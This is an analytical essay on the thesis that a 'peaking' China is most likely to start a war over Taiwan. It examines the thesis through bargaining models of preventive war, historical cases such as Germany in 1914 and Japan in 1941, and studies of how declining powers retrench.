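# The peaking-China thesis and the effect of AI on Beijing's perceived decline

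## The argument that China is most dangerous before its power peaks

The peaking-China thesis holds that China is more likely to start a major war in the 2020s than in the decades when it was simply getting stronger, because its long economic rise is ending just as its neighbours and the United States unite against it. The thesis's best-known advocates are Hal Brands, a scholar of global affairs at Johns Hopkins University, and Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University. They most fear a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own.

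Beckley calls a country in this position a peaking power, meaning that its long, fast rise has slowed sharply but it is still strong enough to challenge others. In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) explains the danger in terms of means and motive. Boom years pay for a large military and raise a nation's expectations. A slowdown then gives its leaders a reason to use their power before it fades. Declining powers often have to cut back to stay solvent, and rising ones can wait, so on this account peaking powers are more dangerous than either.

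### The rival theory

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in the 1950s, instead places the danger at the point where a rising state overtakes the leading one. Graham Allison of Harvard popularized the idea as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian's remark that the growth of Athens and the alarm it caused in Sparta made war inevitable. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites Allison's count, in which three quarters of such cases ended in war.

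Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem*, think this gets the challenger's incentives wrong. They grant that rising powers cause friction, but argue that a country whose position improves every year should put off a showdown until it is stronger still, and that it becomes impatient when the improvement stops. Deng Xiaoping recommended roughly this kind of waiting after the Cold War, when he told China to hide its capabilities and bide its time.

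Weak Chinese growth is therefore reassuring on Allison's theory but alarming on Beckley's. If China falls behind economically, the war Allison describes cannot happen as he describes it, as a commentary from Tufts University points out, but on Beckley's account the risk of war rises.

Brands and Beckley also cite the historian Donald Kagan for the view that Athens turned belligerent because it feared losing its naval edge. A reviewer in Pacific Affairs objects that Thucydides nowhere describes Athens as a peaking power. The idea that turning points are dangerous is older than this debate. Charles Doran, whose power cycle theory traces a state's relative power through its rise and decline, had already described the shock that comes when a state meets the limits of the system at its moment of greatest achievement. Brands and Beckley applied an idea of this kind to China and said when the danger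 would come.

### How the thesis took shape

Brands first made the argument in a 2018 essay in The American Interest, when he saw Russia as the urgent case. He asked whether "revisionist" powers, meaning states dissatisfied with the existing international order, are more dangerous when they are rising or declining. He compared decline to the Davies J-curve, a theory that people revolt when raised expectations fail rather than when oppression is at its worst. Brands thought China's leaders still believed that time was on their side, and that they were acting patiently by building islands in the South China Sea and pushing their neighbours a little at a time. They might begin to doubt this "sometime in the next decade or two".

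Three years later Brands and Beckley argued that the window was already closing. They pointed to slowing growth, a shrinking workforce, Xi Jinping's tightening control of the economy and a growing coalition of rivals. They expected the military balance around Taiwan to tilt furthest towards China in the late 2020s, when the Pentagon would have to retire ageing ships and aircraft but Washington and Taipei would not yet have finished rearming. Less than a month later, the same magazine published a very similar warning, Erickson and Collins's *A Dangerous Decade of Chinese Power Is Here* (2021).

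In *Danger Zone*, Beckley and Brands (2022) describe the sharpest phase of the rivalry as a decade-long sprint, with the greatest danger in the 2020s. As Responsible Statecraft (2022) noted in its review, they think the coming reversal is built into China's situation and doesn't depend on a blunder by the Communist Party. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book sketches a scenario in which Chinese leaders who fear decline gamble on invading Taiwan in 2025. China did not invade that year, which counts against the scenario's date but only weakly against a claim about the whole decade.

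*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023), published in the journal *International Security*, presents the academic version of the argument, drawing on 150 years of cases. Beckley's earlier version, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, defines a peaking power most clearly, as a great power that grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Nearly a dozen great powers met this definition, and in Beckley's reading none accepted slower growth quietly.

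In an April interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley broadened his argument, describing stagnation as a condition of the world's powers in general. He also said that the United States has trouble turning its latent advantages into hard assets on the ground. This bears directly on Taiwan, because China's window to act there stays open only as long as America is slow to turn its wealth into ships and missiles.

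### The argument in five premises

Laid out as a chain, the thesis runs as follows.

1. **Peaking powers tend to lash out.** When a long boom gives way to a long slowdown, great powers usually become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad.
2. **China is a peaking power.** Its growth has slowed for lasting reasons, and its rivals are organising against it.
3. **China's leaders know it.** They expect their country's position to get worse relative to its rivals, and they act on that expectation.
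4. **Taiwan is the prize they would reach for.** If Beijing decides to grab something before its fortunes fade, Taiwan comes first.
5. **Force looks better now than later.** Chinese leaders think they have a better chance of taking the island soon than they will have after the balance has shifted.

A war of the kind Brands and Beckley describe requires all five premises to hold. If a reader finds each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 33%. A one-in-three chance that the conditions for a great-power war are in place would still be terrifying, so this does not refute the thesis. But it does mean that strong evidence for one premise, such as China's ageing population, cannot make up for weak evidence for another.

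A reader could accept everything Brands and Beckley say about how peaking powers behave and still expect no war, because "lashing out" can take many forms. Beckley calls the usual response mercantilist expansion, the use of state power to secure markets and supplies abroad. That can mean loans, ports and tariffs as easily as invasions. He expects the violent version mainly from autocracies, where the state and big firms are closely tied, and when foreign markets are closing. In 2021, Brands and Beckley expected a peaking China to seek dominance in technologies such as AI and quantum computing and to export its methods of digital surveillance, but they thought an all-out rampage across Asia unlikely.

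The argument combines two motives, which would lead Beijing to different targets. The first is economic and domestic. When growth stalls, the regime looks abroad for markets, resources and patriotic success. The second is strategic. If the regime expects the military balance to get worse, it has reason to fight before that happens. An invasion of Taiwan fits the second motive far better than the first, because it would hardly open foreign markets to Chinese goods.

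Derivative summaries of the thesis give too little attention to the difference between slower growth and relative decline. Beckley's test compares a country with its own past, but the case for fighting early depends on how the country is doing against its rivals. A China growing at half its former rate could still be gaining on the United States, and would then benefit from waiting. Conversely, Levy observes in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that a state growing in absolute terms may still have a reason to strike first if its adversary is growing faster.

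### Why Taiwan

The Communist Party treats unification with Taiwan as part of the national revival it has promised, and Xi has said repeatedly that Beijing cannot wait forever. Peaceful unification looks less and less likely. Brands noted in 2018 that Taiwanese support for it was extremely low and that a separate Taiwanese identity was growing stronger every year. This complicates the thesis because it gives Beijing a reason to act soon that is unrelated to Chinese growth and might apply even if China were booming.

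Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, chiefly at one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. American AI developers depend on those chips to train and run their systems. Beckley reported in 2022 that China imported 80% of its computer chips, and that the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan were working together to keep it from getting advanced ones. In 2023 he named two Chinese efforts that could upend the balance of power, the conquest of Taiwan and the capture of economic "chokepoints", including chips.

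Chips matter more if AI becomes a main source of national power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. A country that had AGI well before its rivals might pull ahead of them economically and militarily much faster than ordinary growth allows.

### Why expected decline can make war look rational

A declining state might fight after a cool calculation rather than out of panic or wounded pride.

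In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war would produce. One answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The answer most relevant to the peaking-China thesis is the commitment problem. A state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later, and no higher authority can hold it to its word.

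A preventive war is one that a state chooses to fight now because it expects a later war, or later bargaining, to go worse. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes it from pre-emption, which responds to an attack thought to be imminent. A state that pre-empts would rather avoid war, while a state acting preventively wants war in the short term, though it may prefer to provoke the other side into starting it. Because nearly every war has several causes, Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, which can be strong or weak, rather than treat preventive war as a type of war. In his 1987 article, he argues that the strength of this motivation depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how good their chances are of winning now with bearable losses.

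Fearon adds that a declining state may go to war even if it does not expect a future attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the region's oil, it could have driven hard bargains for years.

In the Taiwan case, the United States and Taiwan would be the side gaining power. Beijing would only have to believe that today's arrangement, in which Taiwan governs itself without declaring independence, will give way to something worse once China can no longer threaten much. It would not have to expect American troops to land in Fujian. An American president could sincerely promise to preserve the arrangement, but that promise would not bind the next president.

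In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) works out how large the shift in power has to be. Two states divide a stream of benefits over time. Let B be the present value of the whole stream. Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure by fighting at time t, and M₂(t) what the declining state could secure. The discount factor δ, slightly below one, converts next period's gains into today's value.

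To prevent an attack, the gaining state has to offer its rival at least M₂(t). It can hand over everything on the table in the current period. For the future it can promise only B − M₁(t+1), because nobody would believe that it will later settle for less than it could win by fighting. If the two together, in today's value, come to less than M₂(t), the declining state does better to fight at once. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

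δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Bargaining breaks down when the coming shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by avoiding war. Powell shows that the same condition applies to pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategically valuable territory, so "large and rapid" shifts in power cause the breakdown in all three cases.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. China and its opponents dispute a stake worth 100. If they fought, each side would lose 15 from the war itself, or 30 in all. China has a 50% chance of winning now and will have a 40% chance in the next period, after which nothing changes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present.

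If China fights now, it and its opponents can each expect 50 − 15 = 35, so peace would save 30 of the 100 at stake. Once the odds have shifted, the opponents could expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a war, 10 more than before. They could therefore credibly leave China as much as 55, which is more than the 35 it can expect from fighting now. The shift of 10 is smaller than the saving of 30, so a deal remains possible, and slow decline alone does not produce war. On these numbers, a credible offer could keep China from attacking unless its chance of winning was going to drop below 20%.

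In Powell's own simple case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the odds. With these figures, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.3, so the condition is still not met.

Powell's condition identifies cases in which no credible deal can prevent war, but it does not guarantee peace in the others. The outcome also depends on which side gains what is saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's 1995 model, the state gaining power makes all the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. China's later share would then be 40 − 15 = 25. It could get 35 by attacking at once, so the same figures now lead to war unless its opponents can make up the difference of 10 at the outset. Fearon suggests that the side growing stronger can avoid this by limiting the sources of its new strength, as powers did in classical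 balance-of-power politics when they compensated each other with territory. Over Taiwan, that might mean restraint in arming the island, though this would also make an invasion easier.

The risk of preventive war also depends on the pace of decline. The example has a single drop of 10 points, but *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) finds that slow, persistent shifts over many periods can also cause preventive war. A state that expects repeated losses has to weigh their total. Monteiro and Debs (2018), however, observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to set off a preventive war are exceedingly rare. Ordinary stagnation therefore gives Beijing a weaker reason to fight than the language of closing windows suggests. This reasoning does not cover sudden jumps in military strength, and Levy lists technological breakthroughs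 among their possible causes.

### What the model leaves out

Powell argues that two sides could in principle avoid war even over a prize they cannot divide, which answers the objection that Taiwan cannot be shared because Beijing either rules it or doesn't. They could draw lots, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. No government would do this, because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize and, again, nobody could enforce the bargain.

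A more serious omission is domestic politics, since the basic model treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a war that is bad for a country can still be good for the faction that runs it, if winning makes that faction sufficiently more likely to stay in power. This gives some support to the fear that Chinese leaders who have promised national greatness would gamble on war rather than admit failure. Levy similarly expects the preventive motive and the wish for a distracting foreign quarrel to occur together, since economic decline strengthens both. But whether war benefits the faction also depends on its chances of victory, because a failed invasion could bring down the leaders who ordered it.

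Powell describes another route to war, through the cost of deterrence. A state that can deter its rival may still prefer to fight rather than keep paying for the weapons indefinitely. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A China with slowing growth and rising pension bills would find a long arms race harder to afford than it would have during the boom.

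In these models both sides agree on who is stronger and on how that will change, but real leaders have to guess and may misjudge both. Brands and Beckley claim that propaganda is replacing objective economic analysis under Xi, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that Chinese leaders see decline coming. If the reports that reach Xi are too rosy, he may not feel the pressure that the thesis depends on. He may also overrate his armed forces, which would make war more likely for a reason that has little to do with decline.

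Another reason to think that speed matters is that a fast shift in power leaves less time for alternatives to war. A state that fears decline can look for allies, build up its forces or try to revive its economy. But Levy doubts that great powers like to rely on allies for long, and economic renewal takes time, so these options look best when the threat is still some way off.

Attitudes to risk could make preventive war more or less likely. The worked example assumes that leaders value a 50% chance of 100 at exactly 50. Experiments in psychology suggest that people take bigger gambles when trying to avoid a loss, and Levy thinks this could make preventive war more attractive to leaders who see only bad options. But the strategist Bernard Brodie thought that politicians rarely stake everything on a speculative long-term gain, and Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death.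 Levy admits that it is hard to measure how a particular leader would weigh such a gamble, even in a single historical case.

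## Whether peaking powers have turned to war in the past

Powell's model gives the conditions under which a declining state would have reason to fight. The peaking-China thesis relies mostly on one set of historical cases as evidence that slowing great powers have actually done so.

### Beckley's cases

Beckley published a detailed account of past peaking powers in 2022. He found nearly a dozen great powers whose growth was at least 3.5% a year and then fell by half or more. He names eight of them and refers readers to a working paper for the data and the details of how he selected the cases.

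| Power and period | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Suppressed strikes, raised tariffs | Built a large navy, fought Spain, annexed territory, sent troops to China |
| Russia, around 1900 | Centralised power; some 70% of the empire was under martial law by 1905 | Occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops |
| Japan, interwar | Turned to authoritarian rule | Seized Manchuria, invaded China, attacked the United States and European colonies |
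| Germany, interwar | Turned to authoritarian rule | Conquered neighbours for resources and "living space" |
| Soviet Union | No details given | Used military coercion and conquest; no details given |
| France, 1970s | No details given | Kept 14,000 troops in former African colonies and intervened a dozen times in two decades |
| Japan, 1970s | Lent heavily to struggling firms | Quintupled foreign investment, bought combat aircraft and ships, patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles out |
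| Russia, after 2009 | Jailed dissidents, banned foreign NGOs | Pressed neighbours to join its trade bloc, annexed Crimea |

The 2023 article covers the same 150 years and tells much the same story. Its abstract, which the John Locke Foundation reprinted, uses a looser definition of a peaking power, as a rising power whose boom has slowed but not yet stopped. In 2021 Brands and Beckley had looked for growth dramatically faster than the world average. The choice matters because an economy growing at 3.5% was far ahead of the world average in 1880 but only keeping up with it in 1960. After the oil shock of 1973 nearly every rich economy slowed at once, so a fixed threshold can pick up countries that were losing little ground to their rivals. West Germany's postwar boom also faded, but West Germany is not among the eight.

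"Expansion" in this table also covers a wide range of behaviour, from Japan's conquest of its neighbours in the 1930s to its purchases of companies and mines in the 1970s. Beckley argues that slowing powers always expand and differ only in how. With expansion defined so broadly, the claim is almost impossible to refute, since any big economy with poor prospects at home will invest more abroad. In China Focus' interview *China's Peaking Power*, he went further and said that every such case had ended badly. That is hard to reconcile with Japan, which stayed at peace and grew richer after its postwar boom.

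An invasion of Taiwan could well mean war with the United States, so the most relevant outcome is a war that a slowing state starts against another great power. Only two of the eight cases fit, interwar Germany and interwar Japan. Imperial Russia also fought a great power, but Japan attacked first. The United States beat a fading Spain, France sent troops to its former colonies, and Vladimir Putin took Crimea from a much weaker neighbour. Two in eight is still alarming for wars this destructive. But most of the cases support a forecast that slowing powers will bully weaker states, and on that forecast China is likely to invade Taiwan only if Beijing thinks the United States will stay out.

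### Closed markets and state-run economies

Beckley's answer to all this variety is that two conditions decide how violent the expansion will be.

The first condition is how open the world economy is. A slowing power that can still sell abroad and ship its goods safely may revive itself through trade and investment, as Japan tried to do in the 1970s. If foreign markets are closing, it may have to force its way into them and seize the raw materials it needs, as Japan did in the 1930s. The second condition is how far the state owns or directs the economy. A government with a stake in its big firms wants to protect them. Carving out a protected zone abroad looks easier to it than opening up to competition, which would mean cutting the firms' subsidies, risking bankruptcies and unemployment, and breaking up the patronage on which the regime depends.

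Beckley reworded both conditions in 2023. The first now also depends on whether the country makes things that foreigners want to buy. The second now concerns regime type. He argues that autocrats can keep the gains of expansion within a small elite while the public bears the burden through taxes, higher prices and conscription. Democracies contain more interests that oppose expansion. In the late-nineteenth-century United States, Republicans wanted mercantilist expansion, while Democrats cut tariffs and naval construction whenever they held power. This suggests that a change of government could slow expansion without any change in the country's growth.

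According to Beckley, all five state-dominated economies that faced closing markets turned to military coercion and conquest. The five were Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and contemporary Russia. This claim is much more relevant to the thesis than the general one about expansion, but the cases are not independent. Three are governments of the same country, and the other two went through the same world depression. Even if the cases were independent, a true rate of 70% would produce five out of five about one time in six. Beckley also drew the conditions from the cases they are supposed to explain, so they have not yet been tested by prediction. Some of the coding is debatable too. Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, two years before it took Crimea, which is hard to reconcile with its being shut out of foreign markets.

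China fits the second condition fairly well. It is an autocracy, and Beckley says Xi has heavily subsidized inefficient state firms while starving private ones of capital. But he also says private firms generate most of the country's real wealth, so the economy is "state-dominated" more in who controls it than in who produces its output.

The 1930s comparison fits less closely on access to markets. Beckley points to thousands of new trade and investment barriers since 2008 and to the trade war that Washington began in 2017, but concedes that the world economy is still more open than in earlier eras. Hass (2024), in *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, counts 93 economies that have China as their top trading partner, and notes its dominance in electric vehicles, batteries and solar power. He also reports a backlash against Chinese exports, including in the European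 Union, Indonesia and Brazil. Strong exports don't rule out the comparison, since Japan's cheap textiles were popular enough that Britain put quotas on them in its colonies. The resemblance in supplies is more worrying, because China imports more food and energy than any other country and a hostile navy could interrupt much of that trade.

So far China has responded to its slowdown mostly by tripling its foreign direct investment and quintupling its overseas lending. Beckley's examples of Chinese force are ship-ramming, aerial intercepts and fortified reefs. These are the milder kinds of mercantilist expansion. His two conditions give some reason to expect worse, but they can't be used to predict when it would come or whether it would be a war.

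### Germany in 1914

Beckley's named cases include interwar Germany but not Germany in 1914, the best-known case of a great power fighting because time was against it. The German economy was still growing at close to its old pace then, so it would fail a test that requires growth to halve.

Brands and Beckley argue that a power can also peak when its own assertiveness unites its rivals against it, and they count Germany as an example. By the early 1900s Germany had erased Britain's industrial lead and built Europe's finest army, but Britain, France and Russia had come together to block it. France was enlarging its army, Russia was adding 470,000 men and cutting its mobilisation time, and Britain had said it would build two battleships for every German one. Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, was breaking up. Germany was still the strongest military power on the continent, but Brands and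 Beckley think it would have been hopelessly outmatched by 1916 or 1917.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, concluded that Germany should "defeat the enemy while we still stand a chance of victory", even if that meant "provoking a war in the near future". Few leaders have stated the preventive motive so plainly. But Moltke was a general pressing his case to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, some weeks before the assassination in Sarajevo, and by Jagow's later account, Jagow refused. Fear of 1917 did not move Berlin to war until a crisis arose in which Austria-Hungary was certain to fight too.

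The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory suits this case better than Beckley's criteria do. As Keck (2014) summarises it, states start major wars when they are still clearly superior militarily but believe they are in deep and irreversible decline against a rising rival. The theory doesn't require an economic slump, so Germany could be growing quickly and still have good reason to fear Russia, which was growing faster. China would fit the theory only if it were losing ground to the United States but still clearly stronger militarily when it attacked.

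Historians disagree about whether Germany was fighting a preventive war. Maurer (2000), in *Europe Sans War, 1914*, reports that most now hold Germany primarily responsible but differ over what it wanted. Some think it meant to preserve its standing as a great power and shift the balance of power back in its favour, which fits the thesis. Others think it wanted land in central and eastern Europe, which would make it a war of conquest. An older school, led by Gerhard Ritter, held that Berlin backed its ally and ended up in a defensive war it had tried to prevent.

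According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, Fritz Fischer, the historian Ritter was answering, traced German aggression to the regime's instability at home. This resembles the domestic half of Beckley's argument, though a regime can be unstable without an economic slump. Tooze, an economic historian, describes how scholars had shifted by the 1990s from economic explanations towards ones based on political and military culture. That trend is awkward for a theory that starts from growth rates, though less so for one about generals watching Russian mobilisation timetables.

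The political scientist Etel Solingen, in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, emphasises which coalitions govern. She notes that today's international institutions favour outward-looking coalitions, whereas such institutions were lacking in 1914. She also worries that governments which take the analogy with 1914 too literally could bring about the war they fear.

The reviewer of *Danger Zone* for Responsible Statecraft, who has long taught a college course on the politics of the world wars, complains that Brands and Beckley present the most convenient account of 1914 as fact. The complaint is fair. The preventive motive was real, at least among the soldiers, and helps explain why Berlin ran such risks in July. But the war is also regularly used as evidence for rival theories. Brands himself, in The American Interest, described it as partly a clash between a rising Germany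 and an established Britain. Because the war can illustrate rising, peaking and declining power equally well, it gives little help in choosing between the theories.

### Japan in 1941

Japan does meet the economic definition. By Brands and Beckley's figures, its growth fell from 6.1% a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8% in the 1920s. But they also say that Japan worked with Britain and the United States on a cooperative security framework for the Pacific through that slow decade. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, after the Depression had begun to shut Japan's export markets. By the time Japan invaded the rest of China in 1937, its economy was growing quickly again because of heavy arms spending. This sequence suggests that closed markets and the military's growing hold on the government contributed more to Japan's turn to war than the slowdown itself, which supports Beckley's conditions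 better than his main claim.

Japan's decision to attack the United States is the clearest case of a closing window in the literature. In July 1941 President Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil, nearly all of which came from America. Japan was stronger in the Pacific for the moment because it had rearmed early, but the United States was building a military that Japan could never match. General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister that October, admitted that victory was unlikely but saw no choice except to "close one's eyes and jump".

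This is close to the large and rapid shift that Powell's model requires. Japan's leaders could count the months of fuel they had left. But the shift came from an embargo that Roosevelt had imposed in response to Japanese conquests, and slow growth in the 1920s was at most a distant cause. Japan could also have got the oil back by giving up much of what it had taken in China, but an army that had spent four years fighting there and had come to dominate the government was never likely to accept that. Powell's point that a war can ruin a country and still suit the faction in charge applies here at least as well as any theory of national decline.

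According to Responsible Statecraft, Brands and Beckley argue that Germany and Japan attacked from weakness because every other option was worse. In their own account, Japan had a local advantage but hopeless long-term odds. Beckley sees China somewhat similarly. In the interview with China Focus, he was very confident of America's lead in the global military balance, but not in the Taiwan Strait.

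He also warned that when a rising power falters and turns aggressive, its rivals tend to increase pressure to deter it, which may instead provoke it into war. His most worrying example was Japan. Many of the policies he thought Washington needed to deter China could, he said, also drive it to attack, and he had no fully satisfactory solution to this problem.

### Athens

Brands and Beckley's oldest example, Athens before the Peloponnesian War, is weaker. Kagan's idea that the Athenians feared for their position at sea has some merit. When Corcyra, which had one of the largest fleets in Greece, asked for help against Corinth in 433 BC, the Athenians agreed partly to keep those ships out of Corinthian hands. But a state can worry about losing its naval lead without having stalled after a long rise, and nobody has growth figures for fifth-century Athens that could settle whether it had. Sparta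 voted for war and invaded first, and it is more likely than Athens to have acted on fear of a worse future.

The Peloponnesian War does not clearly support the power-transition account either. Defense Priorities cites the scholar Richard Ned Lebow, who rejected that account on the grounds that Athenian power was not growing before the war. If Lebow is right, this undermines Allison's founding example. It would also give Brands and Beckley evidence that Athens had plateaued, but they would still need to show that the plateau made Athens fight. Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that the war had several causes.

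### Powers that kept growing

Showing that slowing down made these states aggressive requires knowing how they behaved when they were not slowing. Beckley compares how some countries behaved in a slump with how they behaved in their own earlier boom. Russia extended its influence in the Far East through trade and investment while it was rising, then sent in troops when the rise ended. Beckley says that China, too, loosened political controls and courted its neighbours during the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s, and hardened only as growth fell.

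Comparing a country with itself at different times is sensible because it removes differences of geography and culture, but other things still change. China had a far stronger navy in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and it had a new leader. A rising power might have behaved in much the same way once it was strong enough to push its neighbours around.

Some rising powers have also gone to war before their growth slowed. Brands and Beckley note that Japan won two major wars and gained colonial privileges during its half-century rise. They treat Putin's invasions of two neighbours as a response to Russia's slowdown after 2008, but Russian troops entered Georgia in August of that year, at the end of a long boom and before the worst of the financial crisis. By Beckley's own economic criteria, Germany was also still rising when it went to war in 1914.

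Allison's list of cases has a related weakness, since he selects rivalries in which one power was gaining on another, but it does record whether war followed. In one case from the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Portugal and Spain divided their overseas claims by treaty in the 1490s. King John II knew that Portugal could hardly afford another war, and the conquest of Granada had left Spain short of money and men. The threat of excommunication also helped keep the peace. Economic strain made both crowns more careful, which is consistent with some studies of declining powers.

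Lynch and Hoffman (2020) review studies of great-power transitions since 1500 and find that the vast majority of transitions involved some form of war. Great powers fought often in those centuries regardless of how fast they were growing, so a high rate of war among any chosen group proves little by itself. Chan makes the same objection about sample selection to "trap" theories in general.

Drezner, a colleague of Beckley's at Tufts, asked in his review of *Danger Zone* how its predictions differ from those of power transition theory. They differ most plainly in timing, since Beckley expects the danger to come after a rise has stalled. Testing this would require comparing how often great powers started wars while they were growing fast with how often they did so after they slowed. The cases Beckley names cover only the period after growth slowed.

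## Whether decline makes states more cautious

Instead of fighting, a declining great power can rely more on allies, shrink its army, settle old quarrels and drop commitments it can no longer sustain. Scholars call this retrenchment, and some of them think most declining powers choose it.

### What powers do after losing their rank

The main evidence comes from *Graceful Decline?* (2011), by the American political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent. They compared eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of world output and stayed down for at least five years. Their policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that the declining power retrenched in eleven to fifteen of these cases, and that war broke out close to the change in rank in only one to four.

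Over a five-year period, the typical declining power reduced its military personnel by 0.8%, while other great powers added 2.1%. Its military spending still rose, but by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others. Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and much less likely to escalate one.

The brief argues that retrenchment works, because six of the fifteen powers that tried it regained their old rank and none of the three that didn't try it did. But that difference could be luck. If each of those three had the same 40% chance of recovering, all three would still have failed about one time in five.

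Two of these findings conflict with the arguments for the peaking-China thesis. Beckley expects violent expansion mainly from autocracies, but MacDonald and Parent found that declining states were about equally likely to retrench whatever their regime type. They also found that the faster a state fell, the more it cut back and the fewer disputes it risked, but in Powell's model a fast fall makes war hard to avoid. That finding and Powell's model could both be right if the fastest-falling states were already weak, since a state with little chance of winning a war now loses little by waiting.

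MacDonald and Parent's later book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), cuts the sample to sixteen cases and adds detailed histories of Britain, France and Russia. According to Defense One (2018), the book argues that declining states retrench promptly and in proportion to their losses because they reason that bankruptcy could end their independence. Only two of the sixteen powers stuck to the status quo, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post-Trump* (2019).

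Philip Zelikow, a historian who has worked in five American administrations, accepts MacDonald and Parent's argument but objects to their measuring decline by rank in output. In *Decline or Renewal?*, Zelikow (2019) points out that this measure shows no American decline since 1870 and no Chinese decline since 1950, despite the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. Nor was Germany in decline before 1914 by that measure, though German leaders were deeply worried about falling behind Russia. MacDonald and Parent reply that output is at least objective and comparable across countries and periods, as they had already argued in *Decline and Retrenchment* (2012), an exchange with two critics.

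Zelikow would rather collect cases in which a country's leaders seriously debated their own decline, including those in which they considered preventive war, as some Americans did between 1949 and 1954. These cases fit the peaking-China thesis better, because a government acts on the decline it expects, whether or not that decline ever appears in output figures. Zelikow thinks the larger sample would still include plenty of sensible retrenchment.

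### A slowing riser is not a fallen power

Beckley mostly studies different cases from MacDonald and Parent. Beckley looks for countries whose fast growth has slowed sharply, while MacDonald and Parent look for countries that a rival has overtaken. China's growth rate fell by more than half during the 2010s, Lawfare reports, but no other economy overtook it, so it belongs in Beckley's sample and not in theirs.

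The two approaches also cover different moments. The motive for preventive war is strongest before a state falls, when it still has the forces to win but expects to lose them. MacDonald and Parent's cases begin with the fall, when a government has fewer resources to risk on a war and may already have fought one and lost.

Russia appears in both sets of cases. Beckley counts its push into Manchuria and Korea around 1900 as violent expansion, while MacDonald and Parent date its decline to 1903 and describe retrenchment. After defeat by Japan and a revolution in 1904 and 1905, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, made peace with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. So the same slump led first to expansion and, after that failed, to caution.

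The caution did not last either. By Zelikow's account, Russia's national income recovered to 97% of Britain's, and in 1912 the government began a large military build-up. Its ministers had repeatedly backed down in Balkan crises and now felt strong enough to stand firm. Zelikow concludes that success can be more dangerous than decline, which supports neither the peaking-China thesis nor the view that declining states simply retrench.

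### Whether a stalled China removes the danger

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks Chinese stagnation is good news. In his version of the Thucydides Trap, the leading state attacks a rising challenger while it still has the advantage. "There can be no trap if there is no transition," he writes in *There Was a War With China and the United States Won* (RealClearWorld, 2023). If China stops catching up, the United States loses that reason to attack.

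Gartzke adds that most power transitions have passed without war, and that a trade war can partly substitute for a real one because it also hurts an opponent until the opponent bargains or weakens. He thinks American economic pressure may have secured peace by slowing China's growth, though he accepts that war could still break out for other reasons.

One of those reasons, by his own logic, is that the temptation to strike early passes from Washington to Beijing once China stalls. Economic pressure can add to that temptation, as the 1941 oil embargo did for Japan.

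In *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, Drezner thinks Gartzke is probably right that stagnation makes a standard power-transition war less likely, and that Beckley is also right to worry about what a pessimistic China might do.

Drezner himself thinks relations are most unstable when all the leading powers are pessimistic, and he advises Americans to be more hopeful about their country's future. This might make Washington more patient, but it could make Beijing less so. If Chinese leaders come to share Americans' confidence in American growth, they will have more reason to think that waiting will leave them worse off.

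### China's compromises in hard times

China's own record is more useful here than Imperial Russia's. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), M. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that China had settled seventeen of its twenty-three territorial disputes, often with substantial concessions. It tended to make these concessions when the regime felt threatened at home: after the revolt in Tibet, after the Great Leap Forward, after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and during separatist violence in Xinjiang.

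The theory of diversionary war predicts the opposite, that leaders who are losing support will pick a fight abroad so that the public rallies behind them. Brands and Beckley rely on a version of this theory when they warn that a weakened regime may fall back on nationalism. In *The myth of Chinese diversionary war*, Fravel (2023) examines the times when Chinese leaders had the most reason to pick such a fight and finds that they almost never did.

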